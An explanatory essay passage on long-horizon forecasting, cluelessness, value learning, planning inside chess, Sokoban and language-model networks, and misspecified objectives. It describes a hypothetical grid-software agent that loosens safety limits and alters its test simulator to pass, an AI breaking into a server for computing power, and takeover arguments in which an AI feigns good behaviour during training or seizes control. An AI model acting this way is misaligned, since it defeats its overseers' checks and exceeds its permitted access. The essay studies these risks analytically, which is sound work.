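| Borders, 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts were clearly better than the baseline at 10 and 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and 9 percent to the others. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Expertise did not help with border forecasts, whose accuracy also fell faster. Tetlock and colleagues extend the trend and estimate that border forecasts made a little over fifty years ahead would be no better than always answering 50 percent.

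This is real but limited evidence of foresight over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The nuclear results also depend on just three countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea supplied all five positive answers at 25 years, with two of them appearing in both rounds.

A good record may also be weak evidence that forecasters can predict rare catastrophes. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had occurred, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

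### AI forecasters in late 2026

In 2026, the best AI systems probably became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions settled within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, according to Epoch AI. In an October 2025 run, the best AI was still 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably already happened.

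In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgment. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but these concerns are reasonable.

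*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out another weakness of the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price.

Direct competition between people and AI avoids the problem of old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

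These results cover short periods. The Cup's questions were due to be settled by September, and ForecastBench's human forecasts date only from 2024. A system released in 2026 cannot yet have a ten-year record. Developers can test a system on past events by giving it only older data, but if the system is a language model trained on recent text, its training data includes what happened between 1997 and 2022. Repeating Tetlock and colleagues' test fairly would require a model trained only on text written before the forecasts were made.

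An agent also needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently, which most forecasting questions do not test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions, and that it did significantly worse on them. Experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

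An agent may have an accurate conditional forecast and still not know what its action would cause. Suppose dam operators release a lot of water in April when there is heavy snow in the mountains, and floods are more common in those years because of the snow. A forecaster who learns of a large release should raise her estimate of the chance of a flood, even though the release itself makes a flood less likely. An agent that used her forecast to decide whether to release water would keep the gates closed, making a flood more likely.

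### Do unforeseen effects swamp the foreseen ones?

Forecasters choose particular events to predict, but an objective could count everything that follows from an action. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no adequate grounds for believing that one action's total consequences are better than another's. James Lenman argued in 2000 that cluelessness is a serious problem for consequentialism. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) sets out the argument and a partial reply.

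Her example is stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both people reach every later point on their way home. That delays or speeds up other people, who affect others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of stopping to help.

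Greaves argues that such effects do not fade over time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the action grows with each generation. We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel almost exactly. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability and the average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

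For example, suppose helping the lady is worth 1 and has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. The later effects typically add up to about 80 in one direction or the other, so the probability that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4 percent.

But the expected value of helping is still exactly 1, because the later effects average zero. For any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves therefore argues that we are clueless about which act will turn out better, but not about which has the higher expected value.

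Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all we know is that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten possible colours, including red.

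Greaves accepts that the principle of indifference fails in general, but says some restricted version must be right. Anyone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should give heads a probability of one half. She thinks the old lady's case is similar, because each story about how helping her could affect the distant future has an exact counterpart about not helping. That seems right, though she admits nobody knows how to state the restriction precisely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between these simple cases and complex ones fails, which would leave more of Lenman's problem unsolved.

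### When the evidence conflicts

The reply fails if there are real reasons to expect both large unforeseen benefits and large unforeseen harms. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many children's deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and she argues that the total effect on other people could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

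Suppose the direct benefit is 1, and the population effect is either +5 or −5. If the probability of the good effect is $p$, the expected value is

$$1+5p-5(1-p)=10p-4$$

The donation is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.4. But if the evidence supports any value of $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and we can't tell from the evidence whether the donation is worthwhile.

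One response is to choose a probability anyway, which Greaves takes seriously because an agent with definite probabilities can always compare expected values. She also explores the idea that a rational agent keeps the whole range of probabilities the evidence allows, and so needs a new rule for choosing. A permissive rule forbids an action only if some alternative is better under every probability in the range, so the agent may either donate or not. Under a stricter rule, being worse than some alternative under at least one of those probabilities is enough to forbid an action, so both options are forbidden.

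The permissive rule can leave a consequentialist with very little guidance. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the rule, combined with deep uncertainty about indirect effects, conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists recommend. More caution about risk would not solve this. Trammell (2019) stresses in *Simplifying cluelessness* that being clueless differs from facing a wide range of possible results. A fair bet of a million dollars has a wide range of results, but its expected value is easy to calculate.

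A learned agent with an ordinary value function in effect chooses a definite probability, because the function gives one number for each situation even where the evidence would support very different ones. That number may be more or less an accident of training. Several value functions trained on the same data might disagree, which would reveal some of the uncertainty, but the agent would still need a rule for acting on the disagreement.

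The reservoir's designer avoids most of this by scoring only thirty years of floods and harvests in one valley. The agent does not have to work out who will be born because of the extra food, or whether a larger population would be good. If the designer wants the reservoir to make the world better overall, she still has to answer those questions when she chooses the score.

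## How can a learned agent serve distant outcomes without predicting them?

Scoring the reservoir agent only on floods and harvests defines what counts, but the agent still can't forecast the weather in year twenty, and it may not need to. A chess player with an extra rook expects to win, even if she can't foresee how the rook will decide the game forty moves later, because she has seen many games in which the side with the extra rook won. Training can similarly teach an agent which present situations tend to lead to good results.

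### How a late reward reaches early decisions

The value function stores this knowledge. In temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. When it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it changes its estimate for $s$ by the rule

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the difference between what the agent expects after taking the step and what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate.

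Suppose a year at the reservoir has three stages: a full reservoir in May, green fields in July and ripe grain in September. The harvest then gives a reward of 1. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and the discount factor 0.9 per stage, and let all three estimates start at 0.

In the first year, the May and July estimates stay at 0, because neither stage brings a reward and the estimate for the next stage is still 0. The September estimate moves halfway to 1. In the second year, the September estimate starts at 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so the July estimate moves halfway to 0.45. The May estimate first rises in the third year.

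| Year | May | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Eventual values | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

By year ten, the agent gives a full reservoir in May a value of 0.77, although it has no model of how water affects the grain harvest. It learns one estimate from another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

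The agent can decide whether to hold water in April by comparing the values of the states that would follow. If a full reservoir has a value of 0.81 and a half-empty one 0.5, the agent holds the water. This requires predicting only one step ahead. Some versions of the method avoid this prediction too, by learning a separate value for each action in each state.

Bootstrapping also lets the agent learn before an outcome arrives. Suppose an early thaw, which the agent has never seen, fills the reservoir by May. The agent can move its estimate for early thaws towards 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.73, without waiting for the harvest. But this works only if earlier harvests have already made the May estimate accurate.

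The rule can be slow. In the example, the reward's effect on the estimates moved back only one stage per year. If thirty years of daily choices earned a single reward at the end, the estimate for the first day would not change until about the 11,000th run. An agent that records each run and applies the rule backwards from the last step can change the first estimate after one run, but the change shrinks with every step back.

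### Adding a short search

A little calculation can show that a value estimate is wrong. Suppose a chess program considers capturing a pawn with its queen. The resulting position looks good because the program is a pawn ahead, but searching one move further shows that the opponent can take the queen. Game-playing programs therefore often search a few moves ahead and apply the value function to the positions where the search stops.

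The chess program Leela Chess Zero works this way. Its neural network has two outputs (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output predicts the result of the game. The search spends more time on moves that have a high probability or lead to positions with good predicted results, and the program plays the move the search visited most.

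Leela's developers train the value output on the final results of games the program plays against itself. They use each result to correct the estimates for every position in that game, without bootstrapping from later estimates. They train the policy output to match how often the search visits each move, so a new network can immediately suggest some moves that an earlier one found only by searching.

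These stored judgments are good enough to give Leela's policy network a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any outside search, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). A program that does search needs to look ahead only until its value function can rank the remaining positions, much as the effective horizon depends on when random play can rank them.

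### What wrong values can cost

Suppose every value estimate is wrong by at most $e$, and the agent always takes the action that looks best after one step of search with the correct odds. Its expected total reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent may overrate the state that follows its chosen action by as much as $e$ and underrate the state that follows the best action by as much as $e$. Both states are one step ahead, so their values are discounted by $\gamma$, and a single choice loses at most $2\gamma e$ in value. The agent can make the same mistake at every later step, with weights of $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on. These weights, including 1 for the first step, sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

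With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. If the error is 1 percent of that, or 0.1, the bound on the loss is 1.8, which is 18 percent of the largest value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest value is 100, and a 1 percent error gives a bound of 198. No agent can lose more than 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 percent of the largest value would require an error below about 0.005 percent.

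Searching $k$ steps ahead with the correct odds replaces $\gamma$ with $\gamma^k$ in the numerator. Ten steps of search lower the bound from 18 to 7 percent when the discount factor is 0.9, but only from 198 to 181 percent when it is 0.99.

An agent can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose repairing a reservoir's gate takes a day and then earns 0.2 a day forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repaired reservoir is worth 2. The unrepaired one is worth 1.8, because the agent can start the repair today. If the agent underrates the repaired reservoir by 0.1 and overrates the unrepaired one by 0.1, both seem worth 1.9. It may then postpone the repair and face the same tie tomorrow. If it postpones forever, it earns nothing and loses 1.8.

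Agents often do much better in practice, partly because they keep learning. In the repair example, postponing for a day brings no reward, and tomorrow's 1.9 is worth only 1.71 today. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent lowers its estimate for the unrepaired reservoir to about 1.81, so the repair now looks better. An agent that had stopped learning might postpone the repair forever. Agents that learn from their own choices tend to visit the states they overrate, so they have a chance to correct those errors.

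Many errors also leave the agent's choices unchanged. For example, if every estimate is too high by 5, the ranking of the actions stays the same. If the best action is better than the others by more than $2\gamma e$, the agent will choose it despite the errors. If the difference is smaller, the agent loses little from a single wrong choice. The loss reaches the bound only if the errors are as large as possible, favour the wrong action and recur at every step.

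### An unprecedented drought

Learned values are reliable only if the future resembles the cases the agent trained on. The value of a state reflects what usually followed it in training, so it can mislead the agent when similar states start leading to different results.

Suppose autumn rain refilled the reservoir in every training year, however low the water was in July. The agent has learned a value of 0.82 for ending July with the reservoir 40 percent full, and 0.80 for ending July with it 20 percent full. Lowering the reservoir from 40 to 20 percent would release enough water to save a crop worth 0.3. Ignoring discounting, releasing the water therefore seems to be worth 1.10 and holding it 0.82.

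Now there is a drought worse than any in the records, and the autumn rain doesn't come. The next planting depends on the water that is left, so the true values are only 0.5 for 40 percent and 0.05 for 20 percent. Holding is worth 0.5 and releasing 0.35, but the agent still releases the water because its estimates haven't changed yet. Temporal-difference learning will lower them after the dry autumn, when the water is already gone.

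An agent with a world model could do better if the model treats rainfall separately. If told that no rain is coming, the agent could recalculate the consequences of each choice. It couldn't do this with a value function alone, because the assumption about rain is built into every value. But the agent with the model still has to find out that the rain will fail, and its model may be wrong about water levels that nobody has recorded.

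A learned agent can serve distant outcomes even when the future doesn't exactly repeat its training cases. Most chess positions after the opening are new to Leela, but it plays them well because the features that usually help to win still do. Sandmann and colleagues studied thousands of exceptions by working out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move after an intermediate layer, but its final choice was a different move.

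In 87 percent of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Altering the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the network had learned a preference for safe play that is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

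Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move an average of 93 percent of its visits, so the training objective was not at fault. The network had most likely never trained on these positions. With enough search during play, Leela finds the right moves, so calculating at the time of choice can make up for a misleading habit. This is easier for Leela, whose search uses the exact rules of chess, than for a reservoir agent, which would have to search with an imperfect model of the drought.

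### Plans inside game-playing networks

A network might also learn to look ahead without an outside search program. Jenner and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network, using about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a smaller version could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square of the changed board into its calculation for the original board.

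The effect was unusually large when the researchers copied activity at the square where the player's next move after the current one would land. In one middle layer, this reduced the odds of the right current move enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity. It identified the later move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random parameters.

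The network therefore represents at least one later move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult positions and did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. He also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

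More direct evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban agent trained without a world model. The paper counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to choose actions.

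Bush and colleagues used probes to read from the agent's internal activity where it would push each box. The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before starting, its plans became more accurate. To test whether the agent used the plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then altered its internal activity to favour the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 percent. Random alterations of similar size succeeded, on average, in at most 34 percent of cases.

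The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists largely of examples. In one, the agent plans a direct route, then replaces it with a longer one because the direct route is blocked. The agent also formed plans in unfamiliar kinds of levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar agent does this. For each direction, one or more parts of the agent's network act as maps of where it will push a box that way. Connections between the maps extend a route square by square. If the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop. The agent learned these connections from reward alone, and they contain part of a world model, since they represent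 how each move changes a box's position.

This planner was still adapted to the problems it had practised. The agent trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by adding 40% to the strength of the connections that extend routes, which allowed it to maintain longer routes.

### Plans inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but planning ahead can still help it. To write a rhyming couplet, for example, it is useful to choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line.

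Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for internal representations of a future word that both cause the model to write it and influence the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that such planning increased with size. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

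A model may contain information about a future word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates information that a probe can detect from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires evidence that the model represents its goal early and that this representation leads it to choose intermediate words that make the goal easier to reach.

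How far ahead models plan also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). They found that models keep some information about correct continuations other than the one they produce, but their predictions rely most on recent computations.

These experiments measure only hidden planning. Many current models also write out a plan before they act, and hidden planning over a few words is a poor guide to how far ahead they can plan in writing.

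### A general planner or a collection of habits?

Suppose the reservoir agent could survive the drought by buying water from the next valley, but nobody bought water in any of its training cases. A general planner might think of this option, but an agent that has only learned good habits for opening and closing gates probably would not.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, discusses a riskier version of this problem. Its two participants ask whether an AI that could carry out a six-month machine learning research project would also try to break into a server to get more computing power.

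One participant thinks an AI may have learned many habits of thought that together work like goal pursuit within research. It could know exactly how to break into a server without ever considering this as a way to finish its project. On this view, the AI may become more capable by storing more and better patterns, without searching more.

The other participant replies that research constantly produces new obstacles, for which stored plans are least useful. To overcome them, the AI needs general procedures, such as noticing what it lacks and looking for a source. These would apply to computing power as well as to research questions. The participant also claims that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than obtaining extra computing power does.

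The first participant objects that whether a system can use its knowledge depends on how it learned that knowledge. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name. The second participant accepts that some facts are hard to retrieve, but expects methods for finding missing knowledge to work almost everywhere, because so many tasks require them. That seems plausible for an AI that can already do original research. It is less convincing for an AI trained to run a reservoir, because very few of its tasks would require such methods.

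They also disagree about whether learned quirks would last. Suppose trainers reward the AI for doing research in the style of a particular scientist. The first participant expects this to make the AI overlook some good strategies, even if it isn't trying to imitate the scientist. The second thinks that after months of work, the AI would notice what it was missing and look for it. The quirk would be more likely to last if the AI valued the style for its own sake.

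*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, accepts that future AI systems will pursue goals flexibly. It gives the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever for food. If the rat walks six steps when the lever is further away, it helps to describe the rat as having a goal. But it doesn't follow that an AI has the same goal in every task. If $i$ is a task and $O$ is an outcome, we can distinguish two claims:

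$$\forall i\,\exists O:\ \text{the AI pursues } O \text{ in task } i$$

$$\exists O\,\forall i:\ \text{the AI pursues } O \text{ in task } i$$

The first claim is that the AI pursues some outcome in every task, and the second is that it pursues the same outcome in all of them. An assistant might get someone to a meeting on Thursday and investigate a scientific question on Friday without pursuing any further outcome. The essay's author argues that two well-known predictions of AI takeover depend on the second claim. In one, an AI behaves well during training to protect a long-term goal. In the other, it seizes control to get more reward. The author finds the arguments for the second claim weak and so thinks catastrophe from near-term AI is less likely.

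One commenter replies that a temporary goal can do permanent damage. One copy of an AI might acquire a bad goal from a typo in its instructions, then give the same instructions to many other copies or build a new AI that has the goal permanently. This weakens the essay's reassuring conclusion, though it doesn't show that training produces one fixed goal.

Another commenter asks whether an AI that always avoids causing harm has a preference about outcomes in every task. The author suggests that harmlessness could instead limit the options the AI considers, without the AI aiming for a harmless world. The commenter replies that removing options because they would cause harm is already choosing by consequences. This is right if the AI predicts the harm. But an AI could also learn from labelled examples to avoid certain kinds of actions. Its rule would then be about actions, even if its trainers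 chose the labels by thinking about consequences.

The experiments on games support parts of both views in the dialogue. The Sokoban agent constructs routes for new levels, so it has learned more than a list of past moves. Leela can find a winning sacrifice internally and still play a safer move out of habit. But both networks are small and play games with fixed rules. Neither can spend months examining its own methods, which is how the second participant expects an AI to overcome its quirks.

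As the second participant points out, researchers would have to test an agent on many kinds of obstacles absent from its training to tell whether it is a robust planner or a large store of habits. The reservoir's designer could search her training records for water purchases, but it is much harder to establish that an obstacle is new to a language model trained on a large share of the internet.

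## What happens when an approximate objective is pursued with great skill?

Suppose the reservoir agent is a good planner and compares 1,000 release plans, some of which nobody has ever tried. Its estimate for each plan is right on average but contains a random error. If all the plans are in fact equally good, the agent picks the one with the most favorable error, because that plan has the highest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the agent overrates its chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, from 1.5 standard deviations with ten plans to 4.9 with a million.

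Choosing the plan with the highest estimate can still be sensible. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, the best-looking of 1,000 plans seems 4.6 standard deviations better than average but is really about 2.3 better. The agent can correct for this overestimate by halving each estimate's distance from the average, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The optimizer's curse does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent is choosing among 1,000 plans. Its estimates for 990 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten plans are unusual. Their errors are typically five times as large, and each plan is actually worse than the familiar ones by 2. The agent will still pick an unusual plan about four times in five, because the largest errors are among the plans it understands least.

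### Errors about the world and errors in the objective

More data would shrink these errors, and the agent has a reason to collect it because bad estimates lower its score. It has no such reason to correct an error in the objective. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for high groundwater, which used to predict good harvests, and the agent finds that it can raise groundwater most by keeping the fields flooded. A better model of the river would only help it flood them more reliably. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

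The possible loss depends on whether the error is in the agent's reward or in its predictions. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove that an agent that optimises perfectly loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if its reward at each step differs from the intended reward by up to $\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the error of 0.01 is instead in the agent's probabilities for the next observation, the loss could be as high as 99.5 under their bound, because the errors accumulate from step to step.

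A slightly wrong objective therefore looks safer than a slightly wrong world model, but only if the objective is nearly right in every possible history, including those that nobody has seen, as the first bound requires. The groundwater measure is nearly right for ordinary farms but completely wrong for flooded fields, so its $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound allows any loss.

### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

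Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its proxy objective safe. They first define two baselines.

The first is the best a policy can do if it contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but does little harm. Marklund and colleagues call the expected true reward of the best such policy the contemporary value, $V_0$, because it represents the designer's situation before deploying any AI.

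For the second baseline, an extremely capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. The robot might get its reward from an untrained network that turns camera images into numbers. The robot would then rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest, and little that people care about would probably survive. The best expected true reward under such an objective is the primordial value, $\overline{V}$. Marklund and colleagues assume this value is not negative and have in mind cases where it is close to zero and far below $V_0$.

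An agent's performance counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. The designer chooses the threshold, so "catastrophic" can mean anything from the end of civilisation to results somewhat worse than leaving the robot idle.

The paper's main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could not get such changes accepted. The designer could forbid both tricks after finding them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

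### How many bits does a safe objective need?

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. The designer doesn't know the environment when writing the objective, so the theorem uses the average over all the environments there might be. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be this average for the most attainable outcome, and let $\overline{\sigma}$ be the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. Theorem 1 says that an agent whose performance reaches the threshold must have a proxy $\hat r$ that satisfies

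$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\overline V+\tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward $r^*$. The designer's message to the agent, such as a file of human judgments, must be at least that long. The function $d$ measures how different two biased coins are:

$$d(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

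Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will bring about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group is attainable, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups.

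This takes at least $d(0.5\,\|\,0.01)$, or 2.33 bits, per group. For a million groups, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The general theorem adds half a standard deviation to the base rate, which lowers the minimum to about 1.1 million bits.

But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of terabytes. The difference comes from their assumption about how rare safe and attainable outcomes are. The table uses the toy formula with a threshold of 0.5.

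| Share of outcomes that are safe | One in a million attainable | One in a billion attainable | One in a trillion attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

The requirement depends far more on how rare attainable outcomes are than on how rare safe outcomes are. It grows a thousandfold if attainable outcomes become a thousand times rarer, but only about eightfold if safe outcomes become ten billion times rarer.

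Very low attainability is plausible if an outcome is a complete history. If chance alone decides whether it rains on each of 40 days, no agent has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing about a particular sequence of wet and dry days. For thirty years of weather, the probability would be far lower than any in the table.

The terabytes per outcome are harder to justify. Marklund and colleagues base this figure on the space needed to record one complete outcome, including all the agent's future prompts and logs. But the theorem requires only enough bits to single out some safe outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe, that takes about seven bits, however long the logs are. For it to take terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. They are that rare if every possible log counts as an outcome, since almost every possible terabyte of logs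 is gibberish. But a short rule can exclude gibberish, and Theorem 1 assumes that no rule covers more than one outcome.

### Which assumptions produce the large numbers?

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent. If the designer tells the agent that one flood is bad, the agent learns nothing about an otherwise identical flood in which one more leaf falls into the river. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that no real preferences are like this.

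Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and different cells are still independent. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole cell is. In the toy case, suppose each cell contains 10,000 outcomes. If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, a cell has about a one percent chance of containing an attainable one, and the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to about 230. But if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, a cell may be no more attainable than a single outcome, in which case the requirement stays at 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues assume the second pattern for the coding agent, in a deterministic environment.

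Cells are more useful when outcomes depend partly on chance. The reservoir agent can't reliably produce any particular sequence of wet and dry days, but it may be able to reach "at least 20 good harvests and no flood" under most of those sequences. If the designer cares only about that result, the relevant cells are highly attainable and the bound falls to a few bits. Theorem 2 also leaves out rules that apply to many cells at once, such as "never flood a town". How much such rules reduce the requirement depends on whether they still match what people want in situations nobody has experienced, which neither theorem addresses.

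The number of bits needed also depends heavily on the designer fixing the objective before the agent learns about the environment. If she knew which of the million groups was attainable, she would need 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. The agent could also describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If one in 100 were safe, it would have an even chance of finding a safe outcome within 69 questions.

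The environment can also provide evidence about which outcomes are safe. In the toy case, Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary policy leads to a safe outcome more often than the share of safe outcomes would suggest. An agent could therefore get some evidence about which outcomes are safe by observing where ordinary behaviour leads. This evidence can't change a proxy that was fixed in advance. For such reasons, Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want while they operate. The agent's questions would help only if it described outcomes honestly and the designer could recognise a bad one from its description.

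The theorem is about an idealised agent that no learned agent can match. But it doesn't establish how far short of that ideal an agent must fall to be safe, so an agent's limits alone don't guarantee that it is safe.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A different lower bound comes from treating alignment as a conversation. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on $M$ objectives. They agree on an objective if their estimates of its expected value differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. Nayebi argues that in some cases, however the agents communicate, they need to exchange a number of bits of order

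$$M N^2\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

In the proof, each agent holds a private number for each objective, and the objective's value depends on the sum of these numbers. One agent must therefore send another at least $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits per objective, or their estimates of its value will differ too often. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 5.6 bits. A designer and one AI with 1,000 objectives would need about 5,600 bits, which is easy to send. If they needed a separate objective for each combination of thirty yes-or-no facts, they would need about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and each additional fact would double that amount.

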